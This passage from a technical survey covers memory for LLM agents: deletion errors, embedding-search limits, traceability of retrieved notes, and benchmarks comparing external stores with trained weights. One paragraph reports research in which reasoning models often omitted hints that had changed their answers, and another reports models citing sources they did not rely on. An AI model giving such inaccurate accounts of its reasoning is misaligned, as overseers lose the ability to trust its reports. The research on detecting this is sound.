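The difference probably comes from how often the agents were right. The health-records agent that stored everything answered 13% of its questions correctly, so most of the examples it added were wrong. The household agent succeeded at most tasks even without memory, and its summaries recorded whether each attempt had worked. Storing everything is safer for an agent that is usually right or that can tell its failures from its successes.

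### What a wrong deletion costs

Software that cleans up a memory can keep a note it should have dropped or drop one it should have kept. In *When Should LLM Agents Forget?*, Vinayaka (2026) compared these two mistakes on synthetic questions about people whose circumstances change. Each question came with about ten statements, which software labelled as current, superseded, expired and so on. The software then deleted the outdated statements before a language model answered.

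With perfect labels, deletion raised accuracy by 18.6 to 23.0 points on three models. When Vinayaka replaced half of the labels at random, deletion lowered accuracy by 17.6 to 18.1 points compared with showing the model everything without labels.

Further tests on Claude Haiku 4.5 tested the two mistakes separately. With 20% of the labels wrong, deletion still gained 18.0 points when the errors kept outdated statements, but only 4.7 when they removed current ones. With 40% wrong, deletion gained 10.7 points when the errors kept outdated statements and lost 3.3 when they removed current ones, though that loss is within the margin of error.

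Keeping every statement and marking the outdated ones avoided lost facts, but wrong labels misled the model. With about 39% of the labels wrong, GPT-4o mini did 11.8 points worse than with no labels. Vinayaka recommends checking deletion on sample questions first and otherwise keeping everything without labels. The three models are old or mid-sized and the statements come from templates, so the exact crossover points won't transfer. Wrongly deleting a fact should still do more harm than keeping an outdated one, because a model can sometimes see past an outdated note but can't recover a missing one. A forgetting curve makes the more harmful mistake when it drops important facts that seldom come up.

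Li and Li (2026), in *What Should an Agent Forget?*, avoid the choice by never deleting the original messages. When a question arrives, a language model in their system, RD-Forget, reads the stored history and selects the relevant facts. It leaves out replaced values unless the question is about the past. Ana's letters would mention only Lindholm, a question about March would retrieve Norvik, and a lunch order would retrieve the allergy however long ago she mentioned it.

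With GPT-5.6 Luna, the full system correctly answered 93.6% of LongMemEval's questions about changed facts. Accuracy fell to 60.3% when the system kept replaced values in view, and to 82.1% when the model selected facts without seeing the question. The latter drop, 11.5 points, measures what an assistant loses by deciding in advance what to remember.

The method adds work at reading time. RD-Forget limits the selected facts to 2,048 tokens, but that limit doesn't cover the history the model reads to select them. In the LongMemEval test, the model received only the sessions that contained the answer, which made the task easier than searching a year of Ana's conversations. The same family of models also graded the answers.

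Ding and colleagues surveyed 435 works and marked 269 as dealing with retrieval, 200 with writing and only 66 with forgetting, and a work could have several marks. The largest group of additions, 171 works, came from searches for deletion, rollback, permissions and related subjects, which Ding and colleagues expected to be thinly covered. This should have inflated the count for forgetting, so its share of the whole field is probably below 15%, unless the searches missed work published under other names.

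The labels are also partly a matter of judgement. A second coder labelled 236 of the works without seeing the first labels, and the two sets had an agreement of 0.82 on which operations each work covered. The imbalance is shrinking, though. The share of works that deal with forgetting, auditing or undoing changes rose from 12% of those dated 2023 to 46% of those dated 2026.

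## How embedding search picks a memory, and what can be traced afterwards

Even if a memory store keeps an accurate note of Ana's peanut allergy, the assistant sees the note only if the search ranks it among the top few. Suppose it ranks fourth when she asks for a lunch order, and the search log records a similarity score of 0.61. If Ana asks what made the assistant think of her allergy, that score is the only explanation on record.

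### What a similarity score leaves out

An engineer can break the score into parts to show how the computer reached it, but the parts mean nothing to a person and don't explain why the note mattered. In the two-number example from the first section, the question "Where does Ana work?" had a cosine similarity of 0.998 to the Norvik note. The first pair of numbers contributes 0.881 of that and the second pair 0.117. With real embeddings, the score has 1,536 or more such contributions.

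The score also doesn't measure how a note should affect the answer. "Ana is allergic to peanuts" and "Ana loves peanuts" are both close to a question about peanuts, but they lead to opposite decisions about ordering satay. Some notes matter only in combination. If two other notes show that Friday's lunch comes from a Thai restaurant and that the restaurant's sauces contain peanuts, Ana's allergy becomes urgent. The search compares each note with the question separately, so those two notes don't raise the allergy note's score.

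The log also doesn't show what the search missed. A search set to return five notes returns five whether or not the store has an answer. If Ana never mentioned her blood type, a question about it still brings back the five nearest notes. If the answer was in the sixth-ranked note, the log omits that note unless a developer chose to record rejected candidates too. A minimum score would help only if scores were comparable across questions, but 0.6 can be a strong match for one question and a weak one for another.

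### Sets of notes that no query can return

Some failures come from the geometry of embeddings, and training can't remove them. Suppose each embedding is a single number, so every note is a point on a line. The Norvik note is at −1, Ana's joke about the canteen soup is at 0, and the Lindholm note is at 1. A note's score is its number times the query's number. At tax time Ana needs both of the year's employers, so the top two results should be Norvik and Lindholm. No query can score both above the joke, because a positive number puts Norvik below it and a negative number puts Lindholm below it.

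| Query | Norvik (−1) | Soup joke (0) | Lindholm (1) | Top two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −2 | 0 | 2 | Lindholm, joke |
| −2 | 2 | 0 | −2 | Norvik, joke |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | A three-way tie |

Every positive query gives the first ranking and every negative one gives the second, so the joke always ranks above one of the employers. A second dimension solves the problem. With the employers at (−1, 0) and (1, 0) and the joke at (0, 1), the query (0, −1) gives both employers a score of 0 and the joke a score of −1.

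Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, proved a general version. Take a store of $n$ notes and a search that returns $k$ of them, with all embeddings scaled to length 1. For every possible set of $k$ notes, they require some query that scores each note in the set at least $2\gamma$ above every note outside it. The number of dimensions $d$ must then satisfy

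$$\binom{n}{k} \le \left(1+\frac{1}{\gamma}\right)^{d}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad d \ge \frac{\log\binom{n}{k}}{\log(1+1/\gamma)}$$

The proof counts how many queries can fit in the space if each returns a different set. Any two such queries must lie at least $2\gamma$ apart, so balls of radius $\gamma$ around them don't overlap. These balls all fit inside one ball of radius $1+\gamma$, and comparing volumes gives the bound.

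For Ana, the bound is easy to meet. A thousand notes contain about 8 trillion sets of five, and with $\gamma$ at 0.1, which Weller and colleagues consider typical, the formula gives a minimum of 13 dimensions. OpenAI's smaller embedding has 1,536. The minimum grows mainly with the number of results returned. Returning any set of 100 documents out of a million takes at least 425 dimensions, and returning any set of 1,000 takes at least 3,296, which is more than OpenAI's larger embedding has.

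This theorem depends heavily on requiring a gap. An older mathematical result shows that, without that requirement, about $2k$ dimensions are enough for a store of any size. Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026), in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, calculated how small the gaps in that construction can get. For five notes out of a thousand, the construction needs 11 dimensions but guarantees a $\gamma$ of only about $5\times10^{-34}$, while the usual 32-bit number format keeps about seven digits. They also proved that a $\gamma$ of about $1/(2\sqrt{k})$, nearly the largest possible, needs a number of dimensions proportional to $k\log(n/k)$. Going from a thousand notes to a million therefore multiplies the requirement by only 2.3 when the search returns five.

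With a fixed number of dimensions, embedding search can't return some sets of notes. But a 1,536-dimension embedding reaches the hard version of this limit only when each search has to return roughly 768 notes or more, far more than an assistant needs if it reads five or ten at a time.

### A test that embedding models fail

Weller and colleagues also built LIMIT, a test that embedding models fail long before they reach the proved limit. It has 50,000 short documents, each listing the things one invented person likes, and 1,000 questions of the form "Who likes X?". Exactly two documents answer each question, and the answers cover nearly every possible pair of the same 46 documents. A smaller version contains only those 46. The table gives the share of correct documents each method found, using the full-length embedding where a model offers several lengths.

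| Method | 50,000 documents, top 2 | 50,000 documents, top 100 | 46 documents, top 2 | 46 documents, top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promptriever, one embedding per text | 3.0% | 18.9% | 54.3% | 97.7% |
| Gemini Embedding, one per text | 1.6% | 10.0% | 33.7% | 87.9% |
| Qwen3 Embedding, one per text | 0.8% | 4.8% | 19.0% | 73.8% |
| GTE-ModernColBERT, one embedding per token | 23.1% | 54.8% | 83.5% | 99.1% |
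| BM25, keyword search | 85.7% | 93.6% | 97.8% | 100% |

Picking 20 of the 46 documents at random would find 43% of the relevant ones on average, so the Qwen3 score in the last column is weaker than it looks. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model from 2025, read all 46 documents and all 1,000 questions in one prompt and answered every question correctly.

The theorem doesn't explain these failures. When Weller and colleagues let an optimiser place the vectors freely, with no text involved, 12 dimensions were enough to return every possible pair from 46 documents. The real models had up to 4,096 dimensions and still failed. Fine-tuning one model on similar questions about other things people like raised its top-ten success rate to at most 2.8%. Fine-tuning it on the test questions themselves raised the rate above 99%, so the model could memorise the answers but not learn the general skill.

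LIMIT is harder to search than Ana's store because each document lists dozens of unrelated things that a person likes, and a single embedding has to represent them all. This would probably be less of a problem in a store with one fact per note. Long raw transcripts, which several systems in the previous sections search directly, are more like LIMIT's documents.

Keyword search can fail too, when a document uses a synonym for the search term. Weller and colleagues replaced every liked item in the small test's documents with a synonym, such as "spectacles" for "glasses". BM25 lost more than 89% of its score and fell below most of the embedding models, while Qwen3's embedding lost 38.9%. If Ana wrote "groundnuts" in April, a keyword search for "peanut" would not find the note.

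### Turning a question into a vector

Later work attributes most of the problem to the query's embedding. In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) kept the stored document vectors fixed and, for each question, used an optimiser that knew the right answers to search for the best possible query vector. On nearly all of 20 datasets, that vector retrieved at least 95% of the relevant documents. The vectors that real models produced from the question text rarely retrieved more than 50% and often retrieved less than 25%.

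Fine-tuning didn't close the gap. On BRIGHT, a set of questions that seldom share words with their answers, a fine-tuned Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights found 98.2% of the relevant documents for its training questions and 24.5% for new ones. On LIMIT, it found all of them for its training questions and 6.8% for new ones, even though every relevant document had appeared in training.

The 95% ceiling is less impressive than it sounds, because the optimiser was given the answers. With 2,560 numbers to adjust, it can usually find a vector that picks out two known documents. This proves that a good query vector exists, but not that any model could compute it from the words "Who likes X?". Wikum and colleagues give one reason a model might fail to do so. They constructed an artificial search task that a small network could perform perfectly, and proved that any training method that uses only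 averages over the data would need exponentially many measurements to beat chance. A method that uses individual examples solves the same task quickly, and they admit that the task is contrived.

One remedy is to stop squeezing a text into one vector. Multi-vector models such as ColBERT keep an embedding for every token. To score a document, the software finds the best match in the document for each token of the query and averages the results:

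$$S(Q,P)=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\ \max_{p\in P}\ q\cdot p$$

This score is somewhat easier to explain because a developer can see which word in the note matched which word in the question, for example that "lunch" matched "allergic" weakly and "peanuts" more strongly.

Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, proved that the advantage of multi-vector embeddings isn't only a matter of training. They studied searches in which a document must meet several conditions, each of which it can meet in several ways, such as a search for a coat that is black or navy and also waterproof or windproof. To rank the right documents first, single-vector embeddings need a number of dimensions that grows exponentially with the number of conditions, while for multi-vector embeddings it grows only polynomially. On ANDOR, their benchmark of 50,000 invented products, multi-vector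 models scored 2 to 10 times as high as single-vector models before fine-tuning and about twice as high after it.

Researchers disagree about how much fine-tuning helps single-vector models on LIMIT. Agarwal and colleagues cite earlier work in which it made up much of these models' deficit, which is why they wanted a harder benchmark. Weller and colleagues and Wikum and colleagues both fine-tuned single-vector models and saw almost no improvement on new questions. The result evidently depends on the training recipe, and Wikum and colleagues acknowledge that a better one might exist. Their fine-tuned multi-vector model found 99.8% of the right documents for questions it hadn't seen.

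Multi-vector search takes more storage, because the number of vectors grows with the length of the text, and more computation to score each document. *NeoMME* (2026) notes both drawbacks and adds that the proofs and synthetic benchmarks don't establish that the method performs best on every task. A dozen vectors per note would be manageable for a thousand short notes about Ana.

Choosing a good embedding model is also hard. *LMEB* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 of them on 193 memory-search tasks, using a score from 0 to 100 that gives more credit for relevant notes near the top of the first ten results. The best model averaged 61.41. Size did not reliably predict the score. On conversation histories, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights scored 43.58, while the version with 0.6 billion scored 50.97. Scores also correlated only weakly with those on the standard leaderboard for searching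 documents, so the top model there may be mediocre at searching an agent's memory.

### Letting the agent search

An agent could find both of Ana's employers on the line by searching twice. The query −1 returns Norvik first, the query 1 returns Lindholm first, and the agent keeps both. Several recent systems work like this, with a language model choosing the searches and deciding when it has enough information.

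The search tool can be as simple as grep, a 1970s program that finds lines containing a given string or pattern. In *LMEB*, an agent using grep scored 75.94 on questions that needed one piece of evidence and 58.52 on questions that needed several. That was 4.99 and 7.74 points better than embedding search followed by a reranker, a model that reads the question with each candidate and reorders the list. The agent used about 80,300 tokens for each simpler question and 208,600 for each harder one. At twenty simpler questions a day, Ana's assistant would use about 1.6 million tokens on lookups.

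*Is Grep All You Need?* (Sen, Kasturi and colleagues, 2026) compared grep and embedding search on 116 LongMemEval questions. The study ran five language models in four harnesses, the software that runs a model in a loop and carries out its tool calls. When search results went straight into the prompt, grep scored higher in every pairing of model and harness. The gap was widest with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, where grep scored 86.2% and embedding search 62.9%. It was narrowest with Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, at 76.7% and 75.0%, a difference of two questions.

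When the results went to a file that the agent had to open, embedding search scored higher than grep in five of ten pairings. That change alone lowered GPT-5.4's score with grep in OpenAI's Codex from 93.1% to 55.2%. The harness mattered as much as the search method. Opus 4.6 using grep scored 93.1% in the researchers' own harness, Chronos, but 76.7% in Claude Code.

These results don't show that an agent can do without embeddings. Chronos starts every question by giving the agent the top 15 results of an embedding search, even in its grep runs. It also extracts dated events from the conversations beforehand, which gives grep tidier text to search than Ana's messages would.

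Other systems run extra searches only when needed. The agent in *AMA-Bench* (2026) starts with an embedding search. If it judges the results insufficient, it either follows links in a graph or writes a script for exact keyword matching and counting. On 200 sampled questions, it used the graph for 10.0% and scripts for 23.5%. *MemRetriever* (2026) uses one model to search in several steps and collect evidence, and another to answer. Both designs can miss relevant notes if the searcher wrongly decides it has found enough, because it then stops searching.

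Agent-led search does leave a better record. If the log shows that the agent searched for "allerg" and found one line, Ana can read why the agent picked that line. The log also includes failed searches, so an engineer can see that the agent tried "peanut" but never "groundnut".

### Four questions about a remembered fact

People use "traceability" to mean several things. Suppose that on a Friday in September the assistant writes a letter naming Lindholm as Ana's employer. Anyone checking the letter could ask four questions.

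| Question | In the case of the letter | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Origin: where did the memory come from? | Ana's message that she starts on Monday | A stored source, date and edit history |
| Selection: why did the search return it? | It ranked second, at 0.92 | A log of searches, or a readable match |
| Use: did the reader rely on it? | Would the letter name Lindholm without the note? | A second run without the note |
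| Inference: does the conclusion follow? | "Starts on Monday" doesn't make her an employee on Friday | A check of each step against its sources |

An assistant can pass some of these and fail others. Here the origin is in perfect order and the letter is still wrong.

Two papers seem to contradict each other on traceability because they are discussing different parts of the process. Liang and colleagues credit external stores with "precise provenance tracking", by which they mean tracing a memory's origin. They are right that a database row can carry its source in a way that a matrix of weights can't, although software has to record that source. Cai and colleagues complain that embeddings offer limited traceability of the reasoning process. They are talking about selection and inference, and the score of 0.61 supports them. Neither group tested its claim.

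Human introspection is a less reliable standard for AI memory than Cai and colleagues assume when they say that people can often explain why they recall certain details. *Telling More Than We Can Know*, a 1977 review by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, collected experiments in which people confidently gave wrong reasons for their own judgements. A search log that an engineer can replay may be better evidence of why a memory was retrieved than a person's own explanation.

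### Logs and graph links

Origin is the easiest of the four to fix. The store keeps each note with the identifier of its source message, and it keeps old versions when software edits a note. Merging complicates this. If a nightly process turns three messages into one sentence, that sentence needs three sources and a record of which part came from which. Logs can also be wrong. The older Mem0 release marked memories as updated while their text still gave the old value.

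To explain a selection months later, engineers need a log of the note's identifier, the rewritten query, the embedding model's version, the scores, some of the candidates below the cutoff, and the text of each note as it stood that day. Otherwise an engineer who investigates Ana's September letter in December will be searching a different store with a different model. The log makes the search repeatable, but the only explanation for each note's rank is still a numerical score. It also holds another copy of Ana's data, so a request to delete her employment history must cover the log too.

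Graph links record logical connections between facts, which similarity scores don't capture. Suppose Ana asks who handles her sick notes, and the store holds the links "Ana works at Lindholm" and "Lindholm's HR contact is Marta". The software can follow the links from Ana to Marta and show the path, so a reader can see why it retrieved the note about Marta, which mentions neither Ana nor sickness.

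A path is reliable only if its links are correct. A language model usually extracts them from conversation, and a wrong link produces an explanation that looks as neat as one from a right link. In *AMA-Bench* the agent turns to the graph only after an embedding search, so the opaque score still determines where the path begins. The path also shows how the software reached Marta's name, but not whether the reader used it.

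### Whether the answer depended on the note

A reader model can cite a note for a statement it would have made anyway, so a citation doesn't prove that it relied on the note. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) separated two properties that earlier work had mixed up. A citation is correct if the cited text supports the statement, and faithful if the model relied on that text. In their experiment, up to 57% of citations were unfaithful. They call this post-rationalization, because the model finds a fitting source for something it already had reason to say. Today's models are much stronger, but that could equally make them better at finding fitting sources.

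The direct test is to take the note out and run the reader again. For an answer $y$, a set of notes $N$ and one note $m$, the effect of the note is

$$\Delta(m) = \log P(y \mid N) - \log P(y \mid N \setminus \{m\})$$

A large positive value means that the answer depended on the note. Poikarayil et al. and Chae et al. ran tests of this kind over whole benchmarks, swapping a single outdated item in or out of the prompt. The answers changed in both studies, so the readers had been using that text.

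A private fact in an answer is easy to trace to its note. The reader model can't have learned in training that Ana works at Lindholm, so if the name disappears from the answer when the note is removed, the note supplied it. The effect of the allergy note is harder to trace, because most lunches contain no peanuts and the assistant might have ordered the same salad without the note. A developer would have to repeat the run with a menu where the obvious choice contains peanuts, such as satay.

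Removing notes one at a time also fails when two of them contain the same fact. If one note records that Ana works at Lindholm and another mentions her shift there, removing either one barely changes the answer, so both score near zero even though the answer came from them. Testing every combination takes 32 runs for five notes and 1,024 for ten, which is practical for investigating one disputed letter but too slow for every answer.

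Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Reading it is an easier way to look for a memory's influence, but the reasoning can omit text that changed the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) slipped hints about the answer into exam questions, picked out the cases where the hint had changed the model's answer, and checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models are nearly two years old, but a retrieved note is also text in the prompt, so it too can change an answer without being mentioned in the reasoning.

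It is easier to check whether a conclusion follows from the cited notes than whether the model used them, because the first check doesn't require knowing what happened inside the model. A person or a second model can read the notes and the conclusion and judge whether the notes support it. This would catch the Friday letter. It would also pass an answer that follows from the notes even if the model reached it another way, which may be good enough for Ana.

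### Writing out the chain of evidence

*MemChain* (Ma, Tu and colleagues, July 2026) makes an agent produce that chain before it answers. It puts a small trained model between the search and the reader. This model receives the question and up to 24 retrieved notes, then writes four things in order.

| Part | What it contains | For "Where does Ana work now?" |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | The kind of evidence and the period needed | Her employer, at present |
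| Trace | Steps that cite notes and say how they relate | Note 1 names Norvik; note 2 updates it to Lindholm |
| Actions | Keep, drop, merge, refine or add | Drop the soup joke; merge notes 1 and 2 |
| Evidence | Short statements with their sources | Ana moved from Norvik to Lindholm in September (notes 1, 2) |

"Add" covers only facts that the model can derive from the cited notes, such as a duration. The reader receives only the evidence from memory, so the evidence's sources partly show which notes were used. A note that isn't among them can't have influenced the reader directly, because the reader didn't see it.

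The small model first learned from 5,882 examples written by a teacher model. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it when the reader answered correctly and consistently, when it cited the right notes, and when those notes supported its evidence.

With GPT-4.1 mini as the reader, the full MemChain system answered 69.8% of LoCoMo questions correctly, compared with 63.7% for SimpleMem, the best of the other systems. It gave the reader 143 tokens per question, while SimpleMem gave 3,491. With the 14-billion-weight Qwen3 as the reader, the scores were 80.3% and 61.2%. On LongMemEval with GPT-4.1 mini, MemChain scored 68.4% and Mem0 scored 59.8%.

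MemChain did worse at recalling the user's preferences, scoring 46.7% against 63.3% for Mem0 and 60.0% for a reader with the whole history. With GPT-4.1 as the reader, MemChain scored 63.3% and Mem0 83.3%. A preference such as Ana's liking for early trains often shows in the tone of several remarks, and reducing them to a few cited statements may lose it.

The comparisons with other systems deserve caution. Mem0 scored 20.2% on LoCoMo here, but Dai and colleagues measured 62.9% for it on the same benchmark with the same GPT-4.1 mini. The two teams used different judges and probably different settings, and a gap that large means the setup can matter more than the method. The main results also don't include a run in which the reader got the same retrieved notes unprocessed. That run would have shown directly what the chain adds.

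In ablations, accuracy on LoCoMo fell by 6.2 points without the plan and by 14.0 without the trace. The evidence therefore gets worse when the model doesn't write the trace, though part of the drop may come from making the model work in a format it hadn't practised. An average over 1,540 questions also can't show that any particular trace gives the real reasons for choosing the evidence below it.

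When MemChain runs, a program checks that each cited note was among the retrieved ones and removes entries that cite anything else. It doesn't check whether the note supports the statement. Training rewarded supported statements, which makes them more likely, but a trace could still cite Ana's September message for a start date she never gave. A reader who followed the citation to her message would spot the mistake in seconds.

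Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the system can't recover evidence that the search left out. If the allergy note ranks twenty-fifth and is left out, the agent can still order the satay, even if its plan calls for information on dietary needs and every citation is valid.

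## Weights and external stores tested on learning from experience

An assistant that has filled in Lindholm's leave forms for six months should fill in the next one faster and with fewer mistakes, even if that form is new to it. Most tests of agent memory check only whether an agent can recall a fact. A few recent ones measure whether experience improves an agent's later work, and hardly any of those compare weights with external stores.

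### What a test of learning needs

If the assistant scores 0.6 on its first leave forms and 0.8 on its later ones, it may have learned something, or the later forms may have been easier. To find out, researchers run a second copy on the same forms and wipe its memory before each one. If the wiped copy scores 0.7 on the later forms, experience explains only half of the rise.

The forms must also share rules that an agent can learn only by working on them. If every form followed its own rules, nothing learned from one would help with the next. If the rules were on the public web, a strong model could apply them from the start, and the wiped copy would do just as well.

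Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, apply three rules when they admit a task. Agents must start well below the maximum score, the problems must share a hidden structure, and feedback on early problems must help with later ones. A chain of questions from ordinary benchmarks fails this test, because their designers make the questions independent on purpose. Asawa and colleagues then measure how much of the available improvement came from memory:

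$$\text{gain} = \frac{\bar r_{\text{memory}} - \bar r_{\text{wiped}}}{r_{\max} - \bar r_{\text{wiped}}}$$

Here $\bar r$ is the average score and $r_{\max}$ is the highest possible score. For the later leave forms, the gain is (0.8 − 0.7) / (1 − 0.7), or about 0.33.

An agent can also raise its gain by scoring poorly when its memory is wiped. An agent that scores 0.2 without memory and 0.5 with it has a gain of 0.375, but Ana would rather have the assistant that scores 0.8. Asawa and colleagues therefore also report each system's reward relative to a fixed reference, GPT-5.4's score without memory.

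AgentCL, a benchmark by Shu and colleagues (2026), controls how the tasks in a sequence relate to each other. According to *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026), its sequences cover coding, deep research and reasoning, and test memory and the ability to combine lessons from separate tasks. Lenton, Arif and Mahmood (2026) point out in *Continual-ARC* that each problem in AgentCL and similar benchmarks appears once or comes back unchanged, so an agent can do well on a repeated problem by remembering the answer. In their own benchmark, the same kind of problem comes back with new details.

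### Whole transcripts against managed notes

Continual Learning Bench has six tasks, covering software, databases, radio signals, disease outbreaks, sales forecasts and poker. Anthropic used the database task for its note-taking experiment. That task has 40 questions about product reviews stored in tables with deliberately obscure names, and an agent earns a higher reward for using fewer exploratory queries. Halfway through, a migration renames tables and reformats columns, so some of what the agent has learned is no longer true.

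Asawa and colleagues compared agents that kept the entire history in the prompt with agents that managed notes. The notepad agent rewrites its notes at each step, and ACE updates a playbook after each problem. These are seven of their twelve results, averaged over the six tasks.

| Memory | Model | Reward | Gain | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.3% | 25.4% | $30.4 |
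| Claude Code, with compaction | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.0% | 23.9% | $38.6 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.5% | 18.2% | $31.5 |
| Whole history | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 20.1% | $18.4 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 20.2% | $18.3 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 8.0% | 7.8% | $14.3 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 4.6% | 8.6% | $62.8 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the whole history works better than dedicated memory systems. Their results support this for the notepad and ACE, but Mem0 had the same gain as the whole history with the same model, and its lower reward is within the margin of error. Gain is also a weak measure because a poor score without notes can inflate it, which accounts for most of the notepad's 18.2% gain with Sonnet 4.6.

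Each task has only tens of problems, which favours keeping the whole history in the prompt. After months of work, Ana's transcripts would no longer fit. The models also date from the first half of 2026, and newer ones keep better notes, as Anthropic found with Opus 5.

Asawa and colleagues also split the gain into stability and plasticity. Stability is the gain on the first problem after each change in the task, when the agent has only older experience to use. Plasticity is the gain on the problems that follow. Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had the most stability, and ACE had almost none. Plasticity was highest for Claude Code and for keeping the whole history. Notes might therefore help the assistant more on Ana's first day at Lindholm, and full transcripts more in the following weeks.

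None of the twelve systems learned by changing its weights, so these results can't settle whether weights or stores are better.

### Rules that the agent stored but did not see

Lenton and colleagues tested both weights and external stores on puzzles from ARC, a set of coloured-grid puzzles in which the solver works out a hidden rule from examples and applies it to a new grid. An agent meets each of 25 rules eight times, with new grids each time and gaps between visits. It can request example pairs or submit answers. Each pair and each wrong answer uses up part of a budget, and failing a puzzle uses up all of it. An agent that remembers a rule can solve the puzzle without using any of the budget.

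After these 200 puzzles, the researchers freeze the agent and test it on new grids for the 25 rules, then on 100 puzzles whose rules it has never met. Its score on each test is the share of the wiped copy's spending that it saves:

$$S = 1 - \frac{\text{spending with memory}}{\text{spending of the wiped copy}}$$

GPT-6 Luna was run in three ready-made harnesses and told that puzzles would recur. None of the harnesses saved a measurable amount on either test. prime-agent keeps a note for later sessions only if the agent marks it as global, which GPT-6 Luna never did. hermes-agent showed the model its notes on every return, but they held mostly general advice. openclaw consolidated memories every hour, a process called dreaming. It promoted a memory only if the agent had searched for it repeatedly, with three different queries, and the agent seldom searched at all.

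GLM-5.3 Flash did better with prime-agent because it saved a written rule for each of the 25 puzzle types. It returned to a type with a saved rule 154 times, but the harness put that rule in the prompt only 40 times. The harness listed six notes at the start of each session and chose them before it received the puzzle.

When the rule was listed, the agent solved all 40 puzzles and used 10.6% of its budget. When the rule was missing, it solved 108 of 114 and used 23.7%, close to the 24.7% used by a copy with no memory. The agent could also search the store, but it searched or read it on only 43 of the 154 returns.

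*Memory-Centric Continual Learning* describes four ways a memory can fail: the store can lose it, the agent may not receive it, the agent may ignore it, or using it may not improve the result. Here the store had the rules and they helped when the agent saw them, so most of the loss came from rules not reaching the agent. A similar harness would fail Ana if it picked six notes before reading her request.

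Lenton and colleagues then told the agents to write a program for each puzzle type, check it against the examples, store it, and look for it when that type came up again. With these instructions, GLM-5.3 Flash saved 74% on familiar rules, and GPT-6 Luna at its highest reasoning setting saved 62% to 72%, depending on the harness. Anthropic found that detailed instructions held back its stronger models, but these smaller models needed them.

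### Training the weights on the same puzzles

To test learning in weights, Lenton and colleagues trained an adapter for the 9-billion-weight Qwen3.5, again in prime-agent. As Qwen3.5 played the puzzles, they had the stronger GLM-5.3 Flash generate its own reply at each step. They trained the adapter on those replies, including the reasoning, and after almost every puzzle they trained it again on all the replies collected so far.

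The table shows how much Qwen3.5 saved with this training and with several kinds of external memory. "One user" refers to the 25 rules above. With two users, the adapter learned from 50 rules.

| What Qwen3.5 carried over | Saved on familiar rules | Saved on unseen rules |
|---|---|---|
| Its own notes | −1% | −1% |
| The example pairs it had bought | 37% | −1% |
| A library of tested programs | 65% | 3% |
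| GLM's programs and notes, with instructions | 34% | −5% |
| All 71 of GLM's files, pasted into the prompt | 64% | 2% |
| Trained adapter, one user | 57% | 29% |
| Trained adapter, two users | 55% | 40% |

A library of programs did as well as the adapter on familiar rules, but it didn't help on unseen rules, where the adapter did. GLM-5.3 Flash's own notes saved about 8% on unseen rules, though Lenton and colleagues could confirm this only by playing the test dozens more times.

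The untrained Qwen3.5 solved 18 of the 100 unseen puzzles, and the one-user adapter solved 47 to 52. Part of that gain comes from learning to operate the harness. Qwen3.5 solved 31 of the puzzles in a simpler program that only asked for answers, so the gain from better puzzle-solving is probably closer to 18 additional puzzles than to 31.

GLM's files and the adapter held different information, so comparing them does not cleanly test text against weights. The files were about 89,000 tokens of programs and notes, while the adapter learned from 21.3 million tokens of GLM's replies, 162 times what fits in Qwen3.5's context window.

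GLM-5.3 Flash also solved more than 90% of the unseen puzzles with no memory. Training therefore transferred some of a stronger model's skill to a weaker one, and a developer could have got a better result by switching models. When Lenton and colleagues trained Qwen3.5 only on the outcomes of its own games, learning stalled after a few early wins. The experiment shows that weights can hold skill that carries over to new problems, but it doesn't show that an agent can acquire such skill from its own experience.

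The adapter showed no measurable forgetting, unlike the model that O'Neill and colleagues taught twenty facts in a row. This is probably because each round of training replayed every game so far, which again required an archive outside the model.

Training for one user took 263 hours of GPU time and cost about $1,250, including the teacher's replies. Of the 177 rounds of training, 152 left the adapter unchanged because the new version was no better. An operator could hardly spend that much on Ana alone, but could spread the cost across everyone who fills in Lindholm's forms. Lenton and colleagues did not test whether an adapter trained on several users' games leaks one user's information to another.

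### Whether notes can amount to skill

Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026) argue in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* that an agent that only writes notes doesn't acquire skill. Its weights are the same in every session, so it loses whatever it has learned if it loses the notes. They compare the agent to a person who writes a lesson in a diary and has to look it up each time.

They support this with a theorem about combinations. Suppose Lindholm has 20 kinds of leave, and the assistant has to learn what happens when any two overlap. That makes 190 pairs. If the store holds $n$ solved pairs out of $N$, the agent gets those right and answers the others with some accuracy of at most $\bar\alpha$, by reasoning from the examples it retrieves. To reach a target accuracy $a$, it needs

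$$\frac{n}{N} + \Big(1-\frac{n}{N}\Big)\bar\alpha \ \ge\ a \qquad\text{so}\qquad n \ \ge\ \frac{a-\bar\alpha}{1-\bar\alpha}\,N$$

With $\bar\alpha$ at 0.5 and a target of 0.9, the assistant must store 152 of the 190 pairs. With 40 kinds of leave, it must store 624 of 780. For a suitable learner that puts the rule into weights, the number of examples needed depends on how complicated the rule is. If one simple rule covers every pair, doubling the kinds of leave barely changes that number.

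The result depends on $\bar\alpha$ staying below the target. If the assistant works out the general rule and writes it in a note, a model that reads the note may answer 95% of new pairs correctly, in which case the lower limit on $n$ disappears. Xu and colleagues accept this and say that developers should measure $\bar\alpha$ on pairs the agent hasn't seen. The theorem also assumes a learner that can find the rule from examples, which fine-tuning a language model doesn't guarantee.

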